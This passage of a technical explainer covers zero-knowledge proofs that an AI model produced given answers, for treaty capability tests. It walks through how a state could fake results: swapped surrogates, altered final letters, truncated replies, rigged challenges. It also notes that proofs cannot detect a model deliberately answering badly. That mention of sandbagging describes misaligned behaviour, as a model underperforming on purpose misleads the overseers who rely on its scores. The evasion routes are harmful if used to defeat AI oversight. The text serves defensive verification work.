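State B checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 7 + 26 = 33. It then picks a random number, say 2, and computes *g*(2) = 55. Putting X = 2 into the four lines gives two shorter lists, (3, 5) for the activations and (5, 8) for the weights. State A now claims that 3×5 + 5×8 = 55.

The same step shortens the lists again. The lines are now 3 + 2Y and 5 + 3Y, so State A sends:

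*h*(Y) = (3 + 2Y)(5 + 3Y) = 15 + 19Y + 6Y²

State B checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 15 + 40 = 55, picks 3, and gets *h*(3) = 126. Each list has shrunk to one number, 9 for the activations and 14 for the weights, and their product is also 126.

State B still has to know that 9 and 14 came from the committed lists. Each is a weighted sum of the four numbers in its original list, with coefficients that depend only on State B's choices of 2 and 3. For the list of weights, the sum is 2×1 − 3×2 − 4×3 + 6×5 = 14, which State A can prove from the commitment.

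Now suppose State A claims 34. It must then send a polynomial with *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 34, such as 7 + 15X + 5X², which cannot be the true one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of X. Unless State B picks one of those, State A ends the round with another false claim (at X = 2, 57 instead of 55), and the final comparison with the commitment exposes it. The chance that a false sum passes is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the number of values State B can choose from. A sum of 32,768 products takes 15 rounds, and Sable draws its challenges from about 2¹²⁴ values, so that chance is at most 30 in 2¹²⁴.

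To check a whole matrix product, State B picks random coefficients that combine all its entries into one claim. In one of Solberg's test models, a single large matrix product over 4,096 tokens takes about 580 billion multiplications, but proving it this way takes only hundreds of millions of steps. The sumcheck ends with one claim about the weights and one about the activations. State B checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The activations came out of the previous layer, so the proof moves to that layer next and continues backwards from the answer to the question.

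### Table lookups for everything else

Sumcheck covers addition and multiplication, but a network also rounds, divides, takes exponentials and finds maximums. The prover and verifier agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs for these steps, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 5 and the run used 2, 5 and 2. The prover commits to those values and to a count for each table entry, which is two for the entry 2, one for the entry 5 and zero for the others. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

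1/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−5) + 1/(Z−2) = 2/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−5)

If the run had used a 6, the left side would contain 1/(Z−6), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of Z. The prover cannot adjust the counts because it committed to them before it learned Z. For a table of inputs and outputs, the protocol first uses a random coefficient to merge each pair into one number.

Lookups also enforce rounding. Suppose the surrogate has to divide 1,005 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number. The prover gives 63, and the verifier checks that 1,005 + 8 − 16×63 lies between 0 and 15. The result is 5. An answer of 62 would give 21 and 64 would give −11, so only 63 passes. To prove a greedy choice, Sable uses the same kind of check to show that no other token in the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens scored higher than the chosen one.

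LogUp has its own gap when the prime is small. Modulo a prime *p*, adding 1/(Z−6) to itself *p* times gives zero, so a prover that used the forbidden 6 exactly *p* times would pass the check. This is a practical concern with large models. A 16,384-token run through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg closes the gap by splitting the lookups into groups smaller than the prime.

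### Removing the conversation, and hiding the weights

So far, State B has had to supply random numbers during the proof, just as Bob had to choose the buckets in the marble example. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces those numbers with hashes. At each step, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. The prover cannot predict the hash, so it cannot shape its messages to suit the challenge, and anyone can recompute the hash later. The result is a file that any state can check years later without contacting State A.

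However, the prover can now retry in private. It can change an irrelevant detail, get different challenges and check whether a false proof passes. A billion attempts can make success up to a billion times more likely, so designers aim for error rates as small as Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³.

The steps so far do not yet hide the weights. In the worked example, State B learned that a known combination of the four weights equals 14. Three more runs with different random numbers would normally give it enough equations to solve for all four. A zero-knowledge version mixes fresh random numbers into the committed lists and the polynomials, so State B sees values that would look the same whatever the weights were.

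### From single answers to a score

South and colleagues combined these proofs into what they call a *verifiable evaluation attestation*. In the version that publishes only the score, an outer proof takes the proofs of the individual answers as input. It checks that each is valid and that all carry the same weight hash, then compares the outputs with the correct answers and computes the accuracy.

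Under a treaty, the outer proof would also have to open the secret answer key from the test commitment C_T. With *yᵢ* for the model's answer to item *i*, *kᵢ* for the correct answer, and τ counted in correct answers, the final statement is

Σ [*yᵢ* = *kᵢ*] ≥ τ

where each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The same proof has to check that the items are the ones that ρ selected.

South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" strategy, in which the model runs at normal speed and the prover saves what it needs to produce the proofs later, many of them in parallel. State A could finish a test in an afternoon, commit to the answers immediately and deliver the proof weeks later.

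The 2024 experiments used small models. The language model was nanoGPT, a program built to replicate GPT-2. An attestation for a simple classifier of handwritten digits was less than 100 megabytes. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal the general type of architecture, such as whether the model is a transformer.

A zero-knowledge proof hides information from the verifier, but the prover has to know everything that goes into it. State A's computers must hold the drawn questions in readable form, along with the answer key if State A also produces the final proof of the score. Each run uses up the questions it draws because State A could have read them, so a treaty that relies on these proofs needs a large bank or a steady supply of new questions.

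### Two provers for large models

By November 2026 the technique had reached models of practical size. Three systems from that month prove different things:

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation proved | Integer surrogate | Integer surrogate | The model as served, in floating point |
| What the proof checks | One token by default | Every token of the reply | A random sample of the work |
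| Weights hidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest model with a full proof | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |

All three are built for customers who want to know which model answered them, so the verifier reads the prompt and the visible reply. If State B were the verifier, it would see what State A's model wrote about weapons. To hide that, State A would need an outer proof of the kind South and colleagues describe, which has to repeat the verifier's work inside itself. For one Sable proof of 4,096 tokens, that work includes about 4.2 million hash computations. Solberg has built the component that proves those hashes, but not the rest of the outer proof.

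Anthropic's security researchers built FlashProve with academic and industry partners. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proofs like FlashProve's could help detect secretly substituted models and check compliance with "AI pacing requirements". *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single graphics processor was enough to prove replies from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each token passes through only a small part of the network. The computation FlashProve needs depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token uses, not all 400 billion.

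A FlashProve request can hold at most 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, the proof by default covers only the greedy choice of the next token. This suits a multiple-choice test in which the model immediately answers with a letter. But if the model reasons first, the proof doesn't show that the model wrote the reasoning. State A could fake a crossing by having a biologist write reasoning that ends with "so the answer is C" and feeding it to the model. FlashProve would then correctly prove that the committed model's next token is C.

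FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply, but it accepts more tokens than the strict greedy rule would. The mode does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone cut short as a valid shorter reply. A state denying that a model crossed the threshold could therefore cut off a reply just before the model reaches the right answer.

Sable closes these gaps. Its proof covers each generated token, the random draws behind it and the rule for when a reply must end. Because the reply already exists when proving starts, the proof can cover all of it in one pass, and Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. The verifier must know the complete input, including any hidden instructions placed before the question. The verifier also needs an independent source for the lookup tables and other constants, because a prover that supplies its own tables can decide what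 the model calculates.

Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Sable encodes a block of 2²³ weights as 2²⁴ numbers, and anyone who holds half of those numbers can reconstruct the block. Each proof reveals 153 random groups of four numbers from each block. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to recover every weight. With one proof per item, a 400-item test would produce that many after 48 runs, and State B would have partial information long before then. Solberg therefore presents Sable as an auditor's tool for models whose weights are already public.

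FlashProve avoids the leak by mixing a limited supply of random numbers into its weight commitment. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the limit at roughly 16 million requests per commitment, enough for about 40,000 tests of 400 items. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) shows that any commitment of this type can be used only a limited number of times if the prover keeps opening the same encoded weights in public. FlashProve-Next instead checks the openings inside the zero-knowledge proof. The verifier learns which positions the proof checked but not what they contained, so the prover can reuse the commitment without limit.

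### The surrogate is a different model

FlashProve and Sable both prove what the integer surrogate answered, but the surrogate sometimes answers differently from the original model. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the ordinary 16-bit model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and their greedy tokens differed at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the rate was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If differences occurred independently at even the 6.8% rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match word for word.

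Test scores differ much less, probably because many of the changed tokens were near-ties with equally good wordings. On two newer Qwen3 models, Sable's surrogates scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve has no comparable figures because it was not run on a task benchmark.

As with the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1, the difference does little harm to a claim that the model crossed the threshold but weakens a claim that it did not. The gap here is smaller, but an original that scores 51% could still have a surrogate that scores 49.4%.

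Perplexity limits are more sensitive. The perplexity of Sable's Qwen2.5-32B surrogate was 8.3% higher than the original's, which is an increase in loss of about 0.08. If a surrogate of an OpenAI model showed the same gap on the company's code, then at the recent rate of improvement it would look about six months behind the real model.

State A could also make the gap larger on purpose. Converting a model into integers involves many choices about how to divide the available precision. On one Qwen3 model, Solberg removed 53% of the perplexity gap by changing how precision was split between two parts of the attention calculation, with no extra computation for the proof. A state that wanted a low score could make the opposite choice. Sable's proof would not reveal this, because it covers only the finished surrogate. Anyone can repeat the conversion if the model is open, but if the weights are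 secret, State A would have to prove the conversion separately.

### What a missing proof gives away

When a company serves the ordinary model but proves its replies with a surrogate, the two will sometimes disagree. The company then has no valid proof to send, even though it did nothing wrong. Song points out that this failure reveals information, because it depends on numbers inside the model that the proof was meant to hide. Suppose one architecture fails on one in every thousand prompts of a certain type and another never fails. An outsider who sends 3,000 such prompts to the first has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Song shows that any failure rate above zero will eventually let an outsider tell two models apart in this way, however well the proofs hide their contents.

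In a treaty evaluation, State A can avoid most of these disagreements by running the test on the surrogate, but some failures will remain. In Sable, an unusual input can push an intermediate number outside its permitted range, where the surrogate has no defined result, and an honest prover has to stop. The verifier can confirm this by repeating the calculation if the weights are public, but if they are secret, State B cannot tell whether the failure was real. State A could then report a failure whenever it disliked the answer.

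The grading rules can remove the incentive by counting a missing proof as a wrong answer in a crossing claim and as a right answer in a non-crossing claim. State B could still see which questions lacked a proof. A better design would define how to score an out-of-range number, for example as a failed item, and apply that rule inside the proof of the score. State B would then receive one proof and one verdict whether or not any number went out of range.

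### Spot-checking the model as it runs

FlashProve-Next was designed to avoid both the surrogate and the refusals. The ordinary model runs in floating point while the software records the numbers that pass between its main operations. After the reply, the prover commits to this record, and a hash selects random pieces of the calculation to check. For each piece, the proof computes a reference result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within a margin for rounding. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer.

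The margins depend on published limits for how far each operation on a given chip may stray from the exact result. A single fixed margin would not work because someone could write a prompt whose legitimate rounding errors exceed it, and the refusals would return. In tests on five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million rows from other operations. The goal is for an honest service to fail on at most about one reply in a million.

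FlashProve-Next states that its spot checks, with the default settings, allow the prover to falsify just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply. The system uses three groups of 105 random checks. If half of the items in a group are bad, the chance that all 105 checks miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, low enough to defeat a prover that retries 2⁶⁴ times. Reducing the permitted fraction to a tenth takes 691 checks per group.

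These settings make sense for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, because the swap corrupts most of the calculation, but they do not protect a test score. State A could run the real model in full and then change one letter at the end of a 500-token answer. The 105 checks on generated tokens would miss that letter about 81% of the time, and State A could retry whenever a check caught the change. If the model had passed 190 of 400 questions and needed 217, State A would have to change 27 letters. Always checking the final letter would not solve the problem, because State A could falsify one small calculation just before it, so that the letter followed correctly from a false input.

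Song excludes this kind of tampering from the system's goals, along with tricks that exist only to exploit its internal checks. One such trick would skip 92% of the computation on the earlier text in an 80-layer model, while the proof would count only about 4% of the total computation as bad. Nobody has measured how this would affect the answers. Song considers such tricks too exotic for a company trying to save money, but a state trying to fake a capability result would have good reason to develop them.

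## What it costs to prove a whole evaluation run

A treaty test might involve hundreds of long answers, and every token adds to the computation needed for the proof. In 2024, a proof covering about 2,000 tokens took a data-centre graphics processor more than 13 minutes. By November 2026, the cost had fallen enough that a government could easily afford to prove an ordinary question-and-answer test. Long agent tasks still can't be proved, mainly because they are too long for any existing prover.

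### How the cost fell

The 2024 figure comes from zkLLM, which proved a run of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A year later, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core, without describing the experimental set-up. At that rate, proving a billion tokens would take that core about 4,750 years.

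Two systems from the first half of 2026 prove complete replies. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token that GPT-2 or Google's Gemma 3 generates. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole transcript in a single pass instead of making a new proof for each token. In August the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of AI models practical. According to noze, Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It also declares two temporary limits, a 16,000-token window and matrix multiplications rounded to integers.

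FlashProve and Sable followed in November. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time per 1,000 tokens | Overhead | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 392 s | – | – | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | 21.8 s per proof, length not stated | – | – | – |
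| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 400 s | – | – | 0.42 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 345 s | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | – | 698 s | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, 17 billion active | One H100 | 9 s | 72 to 94 times | 18.78 MB per 1,024 tokens | 17 s |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 23 s | 50 times | 141 MB | 19 s |
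| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 24 s | 41 times | 362 MB | 40 s |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only proof of Llama 4 Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it proves 24 requests together, and about a minute when it proves one request alone. Razzaq gives the rates as 111 and 17 tokens a second, respectively. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model.

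Most of the other rows cannot be compared directly. DeepProve and zkLLM take about the same time per token, but DeepProve's figure is for GPT-2, which is much smaller than the Llama 2 model that zkLLM proved. Solberg corrects for this by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. This gives 30.2 picoseconds per token per parameter for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the improvement comes from newer chips, since Sable's chip has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's.

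The systems also prove different things. Sable's time doesn't include hiding the weights, and FlashProve's 110 tokens a second are almost all input, because each proof checks only one new token by default. For zkGPT, the figures differ even for the same model. The comparison in *zkAgent* implies about 307 seconds per token on a 512-token transcript, compared with the 21.8 seconds quoted above. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, so its proving time for a full transcript depends on how one extends it.

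The overhead figures aren't directly comparable because they use different baselines. FlashProve compares its GPU time with that of vLLM, a fast and widely used serving program, running the same model on eight H100s. Sable compares its own with that of Solberg's serving software, which is slower than the best available. Sable's overhead is about 90 times, similar to FlashProve's, when measured against SGLang, another fast serving program, running a compressed version of the model.

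Both baselines also consist mostly of processing a prompt, which is faster than generating text because the model handles the prompt's tokens in parallel. Solberg's software generates a token about every 2.3 milliseconds when serving 32 requests at once, and Sable proves one in about 23 milliseconds. The overhead could therefore be closer to 10 times than 50 for a test in which the model writes long answers to short questions.

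### An estimate for one billion tokens

Suppose a treaty test has 400 items and the model reads or writes 2.5 million tokens on each, for a total of one billion. At FlashProve's rate, the proofs take

1,000,000,000 / 110 ≈ 9.1 million seconds ≈ 2,500 H100-hours

or about 25 hours on a hundred chips. An overhead of 72 implies that the run itself would take only about 35 H100-hours.

Sable's cost can be put in dollars, because Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 an hour for the chip. A proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at that price, so a billion tokens cost

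(1,000,000,000 / 4,096) × $0.064 ≈ $15,600

Proving four sequences together reduces this to about $10,700, because they share the work on the weights.

Checking the proofs is also practical. FlashProve would produce about 977,000 proofs, totaling 18 terabytes. A single processor thread takes 21 seconds to check one, so checking them all would take about 5,700 thread-hours, or ten days on a 24-core machine. Sable's proofs would fill about 34 terabytes and take about 1,300 core-hours to check.

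State B would receive only the outer proof of the score, not these files. Solberg estimates that the first layer of such a proof would add about 10% to Sable's proving time, or around $1,600 here. This estimate excludes the layers that would hide the weights.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that each token costs the same to prove as in the published tests. Each token would cost much more to prove for a frontier model working on long tasks.

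*Model size.* Proving the same test with FlashProve would take roughly 25,000 H100-hours for a model that used 170 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as Maverick. Parameters that a token doesn't use also add to the proving time. Solberg found that a 4,096-token proof took 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. Attention and the commitment to all 30 billion weights take the same work however few experts a token uses.

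Long contexts take disproportionately long to prove because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the length. Sable proves four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but takes 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens. If the rest of the work grows in proportion to length, the longer proof spends about 193 seconds on attention and 205 seconds on everything else. At one million tokens, attention would take nearly 200 hours and everything else about 3.5 hours.

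A thousand transcripts of that length also contain a billion tokens, but proving them would cost about $500,000 instead of $15,600. The $500,000 estimate extrapolates far beyond two measurements and assumes that every layer of the model attends to the whole text. In some newer models, most layers attend only to recent text, which would remove most of the extra cost. Song instead commits separately to the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier text, which makes the attention part of the proof grow more than a hundred times more slowly with length.

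No current prover can handle a transcript that long, and this matters more than the money. FlashProve accepts 1,024 tokens and Sable has reached 16,384. When Solberg tried a sequence of 32,000 tokens, the chip ran out of its 96 gigabytes of memory. Agents routinely work with far more text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of how fast chips serve AI agents, uses contexts of one million tokens because long agent sessions now dominate commercial traffic.

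State A cannot prove a transcript by cutting it into 61 pieces and proving each one separately with Sable. Each proof would show what the model writes after reading that piece alone, but in the actual run the model may have used a file it opened half a million tokens earlier. The proofs would have to carry the model's stored intermediate results from each piece to the next, and neither FlashProve nor Sable does this.

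If State A had to prove every output token, and half of the billion tokens were the model's own writing, it would need 500 million FlashProve proofs, one for each new token. If each proof took as much computation as proving a full window, the total would be about 1.3 million H100-hours, more than 500 times the original estimate. FlashProve's looser mode for whole replies avoids this extra computation, and Sable's figure already includes an exact check of every token.

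FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's main memory and sends them to the graphics chip in pieces. Pogorelec reports that it needs about 290 gigabytes, and Solberg reports about 260. Maverick's compressed weights take up roughly 200 gigabytes of that. A model with two trillion parameters, compressed in the same way, would need a terabyte for the weights alone. Sable used up to 188 gigabytes for a much smaller model. Spreading the work over several machines reduces the memory each one needs, and DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens a minute this way.

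The estimate covers only the model's own arithmetic, so the results of tool calls, such as programs and web searches, remain unproved. Wang and colleagues bring these results into the proof with two existing techniques. A *zkVM* proves that a program ran correctly and produced the stated output, and *zkTLS* proves that a website's reply came through an encrypted connection from a particular server. One real session with a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check.

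However, zkTLS does not stop State A from planting an answer on a website it controls. In a closed test environment, the zkVM would have to prove everything the environment does. A long agent task may compile software or run a simulated network for hours, and an estimate based on tokens does not include that work.

### Proving a random sample of answers

Cheating is risky even if State A has to prove only a random sample of its answers. In the 400-item example, suppose the model passes 190 items and State A wants to claim 230, so it has to fake 40 passes. Before anyone knows which items will be checked, State A commits to every answer and every grade. The two states then draw 30 of the 230 claimed passes at random, and State A must prove each one in full.

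State A escapes only if all 30 are among the 190 real passes. The chance of this is about

(190/230)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

so the check catches the fraud with a probability of about 99.7%. The true figure is slightly higher because the draw never picks an item twice. With items of equal length, 30 proofs cost 7.5% as much as 400. That reduces the billion-token estimate from $15,600 to about $1,200, or from 2,500 H100-hours to about 190.

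Sampling saves more money on long tasks. If each of the 400 transcripts ran to a million tokens and a prover could handle them, proving them all would cost around $200,000 at the extrapolated rate, while proving 30 would cost around $15,000. The prover would still have to handle each sampled transcript in full.

A careful cheat would fake as few passes as possible. The crossing rule requires 217 passes, so if the model really passes 190, State A needs only 27 fakes. Thirty checks would then catch State A about 98.6% of the time, and getting back to 99.7% would take 40 checks. If the model really passes 210, State A needs only seven fakes, and 30 checks would catch it about 65% of the time. Raising that to 99% would take 104 checks, nearly half of the claimed passes.

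Small frauds therefore take many checks to rule out, though they misstate the model's ability only slightly. The treaty could require a fixed number of checks, or a number that depends on how close the claimed score is to the threshold. The second rule would reveal the approximate score to State B.

Even the basic version reveals more than one bit, because State B has to know how many passes State A claims in order to draw from them. The two sides can avoid this by drawing from all 400 items and having State A prove, for each item drawn, that the hidden grade it committed to is correct. Many of those items will be claimed failures, so about 52 checks are needed instead of 30 for the same 99.7% chance of catching 40 fakes. State A must also prove, without revealing the grades, that they add up to enough passes, which takes very little computation.

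For a non-crossing claim, the checks have to detect hidden passes. If a model passes 230 items and State A reports 183, State A has marked 47 passes as failures. Thirty checks among the 217 claimed failures would catch this about 99.9% of the time. They would not catch a model that answered badly on purpose, because the committed model did produce those failing answers.

All of these figures depend on the joint random draw. If a hash of State A's own commitment selected the items instead, State A could privately try new commitments until the draw missed every fake. With a 0.3% chance of success each time, this would take a few hundred attempts.

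Song's settings for FlashProve-Next show roughly how much work an outside random seed saves. If the seed comes from outside after the commitment, the system makes 153 checks instead of 315 and allows for 2³⁰ attempts instead of 2⁶⁴. This setting also has a higher chance of error, about one in a million instead of one in a trillion.

Here too, if State A doesn't provide a proof, that has to count as a detected fake, so an honest State A should first test the prover on similar material.

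### Cheaper protocols with weaker guarantees

Sampling can also extend to individual steps in the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate numbers in a Merkle tree, then opens a few of them along random paths through the network. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and on ResNet-18, an image classifier.

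Like the spot checks in FlashProve-Next, this method is good at catching a swapped model but can easily miss a single altered answer. The opened entries are also actual values from inside the model, so State B would learn a little about it with every check. For a treaty, the method would work better as a frequent, low-compute test of whether the committed model is running than as proof of a score.

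FlashProve-Next hides the numbers it samples, which takes much more work. With the outside-seed setting, proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on one graphics chip. Sable proves an entire 4,096-token run of a model 50 times larger in a fifth of that time, but it doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve-Next may compare better on larger models and longer texts, because its proving time depends largely on the number of checks. Lowering the tolerated share of false computation from half to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by 6.6.

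*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, and adds checks on the model's scores for possible next tokens. On one pass through the same Llama 2 model, the faster of its two protocols took about a fifteenth as long as the best zero-knowledge method of the time. It resists many kinds of attack but doesn't offer the same guarantee as a proof.

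That comparison dates from February 2026, and the advantage may already be gone. FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time per parameter and token, so if the comparison's baseline was about as fast as zkLLM, a full proof is now the faster option as well as the stronger one.

Other methods avoid most of the overhead by letting the verifier repeat part of the work. TOPLOC, for example, records a short fingerprint of the numbers inside the model, and a verifier with its own copy of the model can run the same prompt and compare. The match is only approximate because of small rounding differences. Song points out that such methods need the weights, the full text and the random seed. State B has the seed but is not supposed to have the weights, and State A would also object to showing State B the model's answers. In a related approach, two operators run the same model and settle any disagreement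 by finding the first step where they differ. At least one operator must be honest, and both need the weights. A second operator that State B trusted would therefore have to hold a copy of State A's model.

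## What the cryptographic proofs themselves depend on

With a full zero-knowledge proof, State B does not have to trust a second operator, but it still relies on several assumptions about cryptography and software. The sumcheck algebra is the safest part, because extra computing power does not help a prover pass off a false sum when the challenge is truly random. State B has more reason to doubt the commitments, the source of the challenges, the error-correcting code and the program that checks the proof.

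### Hash functions

Sable and FlashProve build their commitments from hash functions. If State A could find a *collision*, meaning two inputs with the same hash, it could commit to one model and later present another. Nobody has proved that collisions are hard to find in any hash function in practical use. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 because many of them have publicly tried to break it and failed. The general method for finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function is to compute about 2¹²⁸ hashes and look for a match.

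Solberg uses SHA-256 for the published hash of the weights and BLAKE3, a faster function, for the Merkle trees and the challenges. FlashProve's trees use BLAKE2b, an older relative of BLAKE3. Solberg's security analysis also treats the hash as a *random oracle*, an idealised function that gives a fresh random answer to each new input and the same answer whenever an input is repeated. No real hash function is a random oracle, because a real one is a short public program. Cryptographers accept the idealisation because systems designed with it have mostly remained secure.

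### Elliptic curves and trusted set-up

Some older systems rely on different mathematics. According to Solberg, zkLLM gets its short proofs from a pairing-based commitment. A *pairing* is an operation on points of an elliptic curve that lets a verifier check a multiplication between hidden numbers. A large quantum computer could break such commitments, and so could a good enough algorithm for elliptic curves on an ordinary computer. FlashProve doesn't use elliptic curves, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic believes FlashProve's use of hash functions makes it secure against quantum computers.

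Many pairing-based systems also need a *trusted set-up*, a one-time procedure that produces public parameters from a secret number *s*. A commitment to a polynomial is in effect the polynomial's value at *s* in disguised form. If *s* is 3, the polynomials X + 1 and 2X − 2 both equal 4, so anyone who knows *s* can commit to one and open the commitment as the other.

Two rival states could keep *s* secret fairly easily. Each contributes a secret factor of *s* and destroys that factor afterwards, so State B has to trust only its own officials. A third state that joins the treaty later has to trust that States A and B did not pool their factors. Sable and FlashProve do not use such a secret.

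### When a hash picks the challenges

The random oracle matters most in the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes. In 2025 cryptographers published a practical attack on this step in a standard proof system that chains sumchecks together. The attack works with any hash function if the attacker can choose the computation to prove. The attacker writes a program that calculates the hash as it runs, so it can prepare for the challenge the hash will produce. The interactive protocol remains sound because no program can calculate a random number that the verifier has not yet picked.

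Sable and FlashProve fix most of the computation in advance, which leaves an attacker much less room. But State A chooses the weights, and a large network could in principle calculate a hash. The 2025 attack did not work through a language model's weights. Such a calculation would be easier to hide in a harness or grader that runs arbitrary programs inside the proof.

A treaty allows a remedy that a public service lacks, because State B can send real random challenges. Sable draws about 510,000 challenges for a 4,096-token proof, which would take 14 hours if each exchange took a tenth of a second. Only State B could rely on the record, since a third state could suspect the two of having arranged the challenges. In a faster compromise, State B supplies one fresh random number after State A has committed to the weights, programs and answers. Every later hash includes that number, which State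 A could not have built into its program.

### How much the error-correcting code catches

A cheating prover can commit to data that only resembles a properly encoded list, and the verifier relies on random openings to detect this. The number of openings needed depends on a theorem about Reed–Solomon codes or, in some systems, on a conjecture.

At the code rate Sable uses, a cheat escapes detection at each opening with a probability of about 0.75 under the most cautious proven bound and about 0.72 under the stronger proven bound that Solberg uses. Many designers have instead assumed a conjecture that puts this probability near 0.5, because it makes proofs smaller. Reducing the overall chance of escape to Sable's level of 2⁻⁷³ takes 177, 153 and 74 openings respectively. In late 2025 several groups of cryptographers disproved the strongest forms of the conjecture. They did not forge a proof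 in a working system, but designers who had chosen the smallest parameters could no longer justify that choice.

Sable's 153 openings therefore rest on proven mathematics, except that Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers Sable's exact way of combining lists of different lengths. Solberg argues for that step by joining existing theorems. The step's calculated error is 2⁻¹⁶³, so a modest mistake there would do no harm. Song used the most cautious bound for the FlashProve-Next measurements. Outsiders cannot assess Attestable's system this way because, as noze points out, the company's launch post does not name the proof system or the number field it works in.

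### What an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ means

Sable's soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ is about one in 10³¹, but it applies to each attempt. A prover that computes *Q* hashes succeeds with probability of at most about

*Q* × 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴

With 2⁶⁴ hashes, the limit is one chance in 700 billion. A state could compute far more hashes than that. Bitcoin's miners computed roughly 10²¹ hashes a second in 2025, and a year at that rate would raise the limit to about one in 400. Bitcoin machines compute only SHA-256, so State A would have to build a comparable industry for BLAKE3. The formula also gives only an upper limit and doesn't describe a known attack. Still, a treaty should require more than 103 bits.

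Thirty of those bits come from a *proof of work*. Before learning which positions it must open, the prover has to search for a number whose hash has a rare form, which takes about a billion attempts. An honest prover does this once, while a cheating prover has to repeat it for every retry. Without the proof of work, the error would be 2⁻⁷³·⁴.

More openings alone would barely improve the total, because Sable's lookup check has an error of 2⁻¹⁰³·⁹, which depends on the size of the field the challenges are drawn from. A treaty version would also need a larger field for those challenges. A network the size of Bitcoin's would take about a fiftieth of a second to make 2⁶⁴ attempts, the number FlashProve-Next allows for by default.

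### From the protocol to the running code

A software bug in the verifier may cause it to accept a false proof, which hurts State B. A bug in the prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it may cause the prover to mishandle its random numbers and leak State A's weights.

FlashProve's developers tried to reduce this risk with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, that it hides the weights and that honest provers succeed. Constantin reports that they did this because Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

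The release includes two verifiers. Pogorelec explains that the fast one, written in C++, is for daily use, while the slow one is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof, but this gives less assurance when the adversary is a state, which would look for the rare input on which they disagree. A treaty needs only one outer proof per test, so State B could use a slow verifier like the Lean one.

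Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check, and the prover has not been formally verified.

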